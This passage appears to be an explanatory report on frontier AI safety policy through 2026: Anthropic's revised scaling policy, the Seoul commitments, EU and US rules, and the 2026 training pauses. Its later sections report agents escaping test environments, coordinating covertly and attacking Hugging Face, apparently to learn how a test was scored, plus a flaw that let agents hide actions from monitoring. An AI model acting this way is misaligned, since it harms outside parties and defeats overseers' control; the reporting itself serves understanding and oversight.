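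Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, US politics had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that its standard for security against the most capable states could not currently be met. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

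| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Planning further safeguards | Fixed standards for higher levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
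| Reporting on danger | Reports tied to particular thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The Risk Reports must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

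Karnofsky expected people to write more honestly about risk if an unwelcome conclusion did not automatically bring severe consequences for the company. GovAI welcomed the reports but noted that Anthropic would still judge its own progress in most cases. GovAI also doubted that a report of unacceptable risk would draw nearly as strong a public reaction as a pause.

Anthropic retained two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that can automate AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions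 are at least as good as theirs.

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same.

When companies know little about each other, the level of safeguards they start with matters a great deal. Suppose two companies adopt the same policy and neither can tell how careful the other is. Under the old arrangement, both start with strong safeguards, and each keeps them until it learns that the other has not. Under the new one, both start with weaker safeguards and wait for evidence that the other is being more careful, which may never come. Each company is willing to match the other in both cases, but under the new arrangement companies that are uncertain go ahead. Karnofsky described the promises about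 competitors as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, and said that a real solution would need a different mechanism.

In October 2023, one critic recommended a structure similar to the new one. Each company would publish one policy for acting alone and a stricter one for acting under an agreement, and the critic thought that a company whose two policies were identical had made a mistake. Version 3.0 makes this distinction, but by then Anthropic had described the stricter promise as its own for more than two years.

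### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It paused some of its training in August. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Under version 3.4, complete reports would go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, who would still see a lightly redacted version.

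The most important changes concern the threshold for automated AI research, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

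Anthropic measures this kind of progress by multiplication. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined increase is ninefold (3 × 3). At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Readers of version 3.0 could have taken the threshold to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which would probably happen much earlier. Version 3.1 ruled this out. Version 3.4 also excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress would have slowed to a threefold increase a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but this does not cross the threshold because the overall rate has not changed.

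Anthropic says it made the two clarifications because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress does not show that an acceleration is coming. That may be right, but both clarifications make the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic itself would bear the burden of reaching it.

The non-binding goals have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed a goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways past its filters for biological weapons, and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders rewarded for the same work. This supports Karnofsky's view that people work hardest towards ambitious but achievable targets. But Anthropic set the target and judged the result, and meeting it did not require the company to hold back a model.

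Anthropic has also kept publishing its assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. The report acknowledges that the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and it includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

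In November 2026, shortly before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Even if a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it is clearly ahead or can see that its competitors are being careful. Both conditions could fail in a close race with secretive rivals.

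### The argument over pausing alone

Karnofsky expects some rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He concedes that a pause might convince people that the danger was real, but he argues that it could also make a wider slowdown less likely. In his view, companies are more willing to accept limits on everyone if they don't expect to win the race, so the leader can propose such limits most credibly, while a company that has already stopped has less to offer in a deal.

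This argument depends on the leader making the offer. While it is ahead, it can keep waiting for better evidence or a more favourable government, and once it falls behind, it has lost its advantage. A rival also needs to know what the leader would accept. A threshold fixed in advance would help with both problems, but Anthropic found such a threshold unacceptable.

Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause, and he has a private document describing circumstances in which he would favour one. He is unwilling to promise a pause in those circumstances, because the right decision would depend on the political climate and on what evidence Anthropic could show others. This leaves the company free to respond sensibly to events, but rivals can't rely on conditions they haven't seen.

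Some object that a promise Anthropic can revise at any time is not a promise. He replies that revising the policy was slow and difficult. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. That difficulty may have helped keep the work on ASL-3 going, but it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the more demanding requirements before it had to meet them.

Several readers worried about the effect on other companies. One thought at least one developer should be committed to proving its models safe, because otherwise the industry would come to see releasing models without such proof as normal. Another compared Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations to a meat eater preaching veganism. GovAI feared that companies which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might weaken their own without adopting its Risk Reports.

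Another reader disputed the assumption that a careful developer does good by staying in the race. This reader argued that a developer stops being careful if it keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast.

Karnofsky replies to these critics that such a policy would not have slowed any frontier developer much anyway. Admitting this shows governments that they can't leave safety to the companies. GovAI reached a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic's choices. If Anthropic left the promise in its policy and honoured it, the company would fall behind. If it used the escape clause instead, it would be tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred an open admission to either, and had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

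Anthropic could also have kept the old policy until it had to use the escape clause. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong. But he thought staff needed to know whether to work on safeguards they could achieve or on ones that would in theory make the risk very low, and for that reason he considered the new Roadmap incompatible with the old policy. Waiting would have preserved the chance that a model would cross a threshold at the same time as the politics changed. It would also have kept up the pressure on staff to find that no model had crossed one.

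GovAI thought that if no company can act safely alone, as Anthropic reasoned, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind all companies. It also thought Anthropic could still promise a minimum number of safety staff or require its board to approve the release of very capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for AI legislation and set out voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

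### The dispute over the whole strategy

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the original policy, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind a condition for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into companies' policies. Under his plan, companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would then turn those promises into law. By the time models might be able to seize power, researchers would ideally understand the models' inner workings well enough to check them for deception. A company whose model could not pass this check would have to stop scaling until the model could.

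Like Barnes and Chan, he expected companies to agree more readily to a promise that would burden them only later. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted a standard and 20 percent were going ahead without it.

In 2026 Hubinger wrote that people should put less weight on this plan. He said it had always depended heavily on the policies becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Some governments require companies to publish safety frameworks, but his plan needed laws that would make a company stop.

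Habryka argued more broadly that people worried about AI had to choose in 2023 between asking governments to slow AI down directly and asking companies and governments for conditional promises. He estimated that about 60 percent of their talent and money went into the conditional approach. He considers it a failure because, he says, no test gives a clear enough result to trigger a promise, and nobody would be truly bound to act if one did.

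He wants campaigners to turn to measures that take effect at once, such as making developers liable for harm caused by their models and halting the construction of data centres. He would judge these measures by how much they slow the growth of AI's abilities now and how much easier they make it to slow that growth later. He also thinks experts should have spent more time explaining the risk of human extinction directly to politicians.

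Karnofsky agreed that there had been much less political support for slowing AI than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more strongly against calls for an immediate pause, because he had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs and more for rules based on tests and if-then commitments. With hindsight, he thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where the original policy implied stopping. Researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models, and the earlier pause would have prevented almost no risk.

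Habryka replied that he had not been defending a sudden pause in 2023. He pointed instead to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and to members of Congress who had proposed a moratorium on data centres. He acknowledged that much of the support for such a moratorium came from environmental concerns, which he thought were confused, but he believed general unease about AI mattered more.

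The conditional approach produced company policies, better filters and laws about disclosure. Campaigns for direct limits have achieved less, but if Habryka's 60 percent estimate is roughly right, they also had fewer people and less money. Karnofsky disputes that picture, saying that tests of dangerous capabilities attracted more effort than if-then commitments did and are useful for other reasons. The record can't show what Habryka's preferred campaigns would have achieved with the same support.

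Barnes joined the discussion and wrote that METR's main task is to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that a catastrophe does not take the world by surprise. She wants METR to be neutral and even boring, and to explain rather than persuade. If politicians become more willing to act, its work could help them respond sensibly. METR can also find problems that companies have missed in their own safety work, and make companies more likely to publish and study incidents in which models misbehave.

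She thought this purpose had stayed broadly the same since METR began, though she said she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. Her 2023 talk did emphasize them more. In her 2026 account, METR supplies the evidence, and companies and governments decide how to respond.

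## From company promises to international commitments and law

Anthropic concluded in 2026 that it could not keep a demanding promise to pause while its rivals carried on. Companies might find such a promise easier to keep if they all made it, and a law could bind those that would never make one. Governments have tried both approaches since 2024.

### What 16 companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, as a summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed. The UK government emphasised that the signatories also included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

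In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only if it judged that its safeguards kept the remaining risk below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could do this, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

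This resembles the standard that Barnes proposed a year earlier. Competitors in several countries promised, before any of them had a dangerous model, not to build one they couldn't make safe. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. Companies can define a threshold by what a model can do, by its estimated risk, or by how people will use it, so a company may struggle to tell whether a rival's threshold is stricter than its own.

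The commitments also contain no penalties, and other companies don't have to pause when one company's model crosses a threshold. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic could cite this provision to defend dropping its general promise to pause, although the change is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all in the extreme case.

Common thresholds would have made the promises easier to compare. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to work on such thresholds for risks including biological and chemical weapons. China was not one of the 27, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* noted. The countries hoped to have proposals by the French summit in early 2025. The European rules published in July 2025 still left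 each developer to write its own thresholds.

### Which signatories wrote a policy

More companies have written safety policies since Seoul. Meta and xAI had none when they signed, and both had one by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the policies of eight companies with the European Union's code for AI developers. It listed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

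Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, promised at Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025. It has since released GLM-5.2, one of the leading open-weight models. Z.ai may take precautions that it hasn't published, but rivals can't base their own restraint on precautions they don't know about.

Five of the six Seoul signatories in the comparison had a policy, and neither of the other two companies did. This doesn't show how much the commitments achieved, because companies that were willing to write a policy were probably also more willing to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies before the summit.

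The policies also differ on when work has to stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level, and during development only at the "Critical" level. Under Meta's framework, the company withholds a high-risk model and stops development if the risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made no general promise to do either. A test result could therefore stop one company from selling a model while another is still free to finish a similar one.

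### The European rule on proceeding

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), every frontier model exceeded that threshold in July 2025. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

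A Code of Practice, published the same month, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they obey the law. But developers that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The code has a rule that comes close to requiring a pause. Under Measure 4.2, which *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the signatory must make them acceptable, which can mean withholding the model or recalling one already on sale. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead.

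The company itself decides what is acceptable, by a method set out in Measure 4.1. For the main risks, it has to:

1. define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached
2. explain how it uses those levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable
3. justify why that method is good enough
4. leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do.

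Before selling the model, the company must send the European Commission's AI Office a report defending its decision. In the report, the company must state the conditions under which the defence would no longer hold, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A regulator can therefore see the reasoning and object to it, which the Seoul commitments did not provide for. A company that set its thresholds unreasonably high would at least have to explain them.

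The rule also favours caution in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that a risk is either low or high. A signatory must find the risk acceptable before going ahead, so doubt should count against doing so. But a company can add safeguards and then find the risk acceptable, much as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These protections partly answer the complaint that evaluators can't criticise companies without losing access, although they help most after a model is released.

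### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office can escalate a case. The office starts by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Under the law quoted in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model.

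Losing access to the European market may cost a company more than a fine. The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, equals about 11 days' sales. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe (an invented share), all of which depends on one model, and can't sell that model there for six months. It would lose 12.5 percent of its annual turnover, about four times the maximum fine. That is a strong reason to meet the European rules before launching there, but a company that gives up the European market for a while can keep building and selling elsewhere.

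The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, some of them to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data, which have little to do with delaying dangerous systems.

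In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still did not have an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She added that the Commission could open investigations.

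These questions may lead to better safeguards, but a company can answer them without stopping anything. They also show that the Commission is far from being able to halt a training run, because a regulator that learns about an escaped agent from a newspaper probably won't know in time that a company is about to train a more dangerous one.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that makes a similar complaint. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, up to removing a model from the market.

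Virkkunen also said, in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her position is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to describe their models more mildly. Incident reporting and outside tests matter partly because they make it harder for a company to benefit from keeping quiet.

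### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi lists the main elements of the two laws' approach: public safety frameworks and reports on models, on the risks of using them internally, and on incidents.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum for how strict a framework must be, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer could rewrite the framework instead of holding the model back.

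New York came closer to banning dangerous models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments dropped that ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Even the original ban covered only release, so a company could have trained such a model and used it internally.

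Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan says her federal bill would replace the Illinois, California and New York laws with national rules.

### Bills in Congress

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. Trahan had introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

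The bill's requirements increase with a company's size. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion article critical of the bill, explains that large developers would have to publish a framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate. Someone other than the developer would then assess whether its thresholds are strict enough, which would be a real change.

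The bill would also let the government impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. This comes closer to a power to halt a model than anything in SB 53, but Barnes wanted companies to stop well before the danger was that close. thezvi, who had not yet studied the bill in full, pointed out that it does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. Only one official in the Commerce Department could enforce the bill, so nobody could act if that official did not.

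Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but the bill was still being rewritten in late November. Trahan had published an outline but not the full text, and the outline would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and voter surveys suggest worries about AI and data centres helped them win.

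Two other bills deal more directly with stopping models or punishing companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers. It would cover a model only once that model had earned enough revenue, so new models would start outside the rules. It also leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can switch off after release.

The second bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue earns about $13.7 million a day, so a single violation would cost it less than 2 percent of its daily revenue. The maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, about $20 million a day according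 to thezvi, would be much harder for such a company to ignore.

### Does voluntary practice become law?

By February 2026, Karnofsky thought his hope of turning company practice into regulation had partly come true. A requirement to have something like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising laws that had passed or nearly passed. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses.

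A reader replied that Measure 4.2 already does this, because it forbids companies from proceeding unless they find the risks acceptable. The reader also cited the California and New York laws, which require companies to follow their own frameworks, and asked what kind of regulation would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise.

The reader is right that the European code's wording covers development as well as sale, but Karnofsky is closer to the truth about its practical effect so far. Regulators can hold a company to less once it has loosened its own policy, at least under a law like California's. In Europe, the outcome depends on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its definition of acceptable risk is wrong. The code could force a pause if the office does this before a training run, but if the office usually accepts the company's judgement, the code mainly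 requires good paperwork and better safeguards.

The European case also suggests that laws can do more than copy what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company practices with the code's safety measures. CSET judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. The code now also influences guidance written for companies. A model safety framework that METR (2025) published for companies to adapt draws mainly on the code and only secondarily on existing company policies.

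Karnofsky thinks laws don't require pauses because politicians care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, this route to regulation will tend to leave out whatever companies find most burdensome. Companies had published frameworks and run tests for years before legislators required them, but no company had made a habit of halting development at a threshold. A law that requires a pause would probably need a different source of support, such as public alarm after an accident.

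### Which developers are covered

Many of the companies near the frontier have joined at least one of these arrangements, but the gaps are mostly in the same place:

| Developer | Among the first 16 Seoul signatories | Policy listed in November 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused to sign in 2025 |
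| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not among the 2025 signatories |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | Not among the 2025 signatories |

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, was not among the first Seoul signatories either. So the companies most likely to continue if American developers stopped have promised the least.

The AI Act applies to companies even if they refuse to sign the European code. The European Commission says the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An open licence doesn't exempt a model that poses a systemic risk. The law therefore formally applies to Z.ai and DeepSeek. But the Commission's strongest power is to remove a model from sale, which has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded, and none on a model that a company builds and uses in China.

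American state laws have a similar limit. SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company can avoid them even if its model is just as capable. A foreign company with no staff or assets in the state is also hard to fine.

Rules based on computing power become easier to avoid over time. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability needs 10²⁷ operations to train, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year (both figures are invented). After a little more than two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. After a little more than four years, it could stay below the European threshold too. Regulators can revise the thresholds, but only after they notice that training a dangerous model takes less computing power than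 before.

### How far open-weight models would limit the delay

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The same month, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. These figures roughly indicate how much delay a law or agreement could achieve if it stopped only the closed developers.

Suppose a closed developer would otherwise build a dangerous system in month 12, and an open-weight developer outside the agreement would match it four months later. Even if every closed developer stops for good, the first dangerous system arrives in month 16, a delay of four months, or eight if CAISI's figure for the lag is more accurate. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities of detection and compliance (0.7 × 0.5) reduces the expected delay to between 1.4 and 2.8 months, far less than the year Barnes and Chan hoped for.

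The real delay could be longer than the measured lag if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders, because the lag was measured while the leaders were still advancing, and these developers would need more time to make the same progress alone. The delay could be shorter if a developer not covered by the restrictions kept its best models private and was closer to the leaders than its public releases suggested.

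An open release also weakens one of the European safeguards. Under the code, a signatory no longer has to protect a model's weights from theft once anyone can download a more capable model. This is reasonable, because a thief could download the better model instead. But if open models are four to eight months behind, a frontier model will lose that protection within about that time, unless its developer chooses to keep it.

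Bringing one leading open-weight developer into an agreement could therefore add more delay than stricter rules for Anthropic or OpenAI. Zhipu.ai signed the commitments at Seoul, so a Chinese developer may be willing to make such a promise. But Zhipu.ai has not published the framework it promised there, and the other signatories could do little to make it follow through.

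## The pauses of 2026 and the calls for a shared slowdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused some work again in September. No law or agreement made any frontier developer stop training that year. By September, the chief executives of both companies were saying that the industry should slow down. These months were the likeliest time for other developers to follow a company that had found a danger in its own models.

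### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test left their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human guidance. OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it had been training since May or June and never intended to release.

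The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's report of 26 August describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Barnes had planned for a different kind of warning, and nobody had designed a test to see whether agents would attack outsiders. But an attack on a real company is much harder to dismiss than a test score, and the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics had said they would respond to this kind of demonstration.

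### What OpenAI stopped after the intrusion

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon set up a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, but smaller training runs and tests continued, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

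OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not say when it had paused the large run. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents, it lasted 39 days.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimated that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. If computing power were the only limit and every job needed monitoring, this would add 2.4 months to a year's work. The true delay is smaller, because only some of OpenAI's work needs this monitoring and the company can buy more chips. But even a fifth of 2.4 months would be about as long as the two-week pause, and the delay would recur every year.

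### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August OpenAI also stopped some work because of a test result. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

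On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached this level. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also expanded its safety testing. Some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and continued, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August.

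An if-then commitment triggered this pause, which OpenAI began before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. The July intrusion did not affect the test result, because Astra was not among the models involved. But the two events overlapped, and OpenAI cited both as reasons for slowing down that month.

The threshold had not prevented the intrusion. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face had not been rated Critical and could keep training. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned changes.

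OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

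OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not publish its original dates, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. It used the time to run its own safety tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the July intrusion. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did.

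### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company also decided not to train the affected model any further. This pause covered more than the August one, and OpenAI imposed it because of the incident, although no model had crossed a new capability threshold.

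During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

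OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

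Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirmed that the company had held the model back.

GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned October release date, so outsiders have a better idea of the counterfactual than they have for Astra. Without the bad results, customers would probably have had the model that month. But by late 2026 Gray Swan's tracker included a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have skipped a version and continued the series.

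### Did any rival stop too?

Anthropic came closest to matching OpenAI's August pause. In July it had disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed security tests and got into outside organisations' real systems (described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. Its other work continued, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

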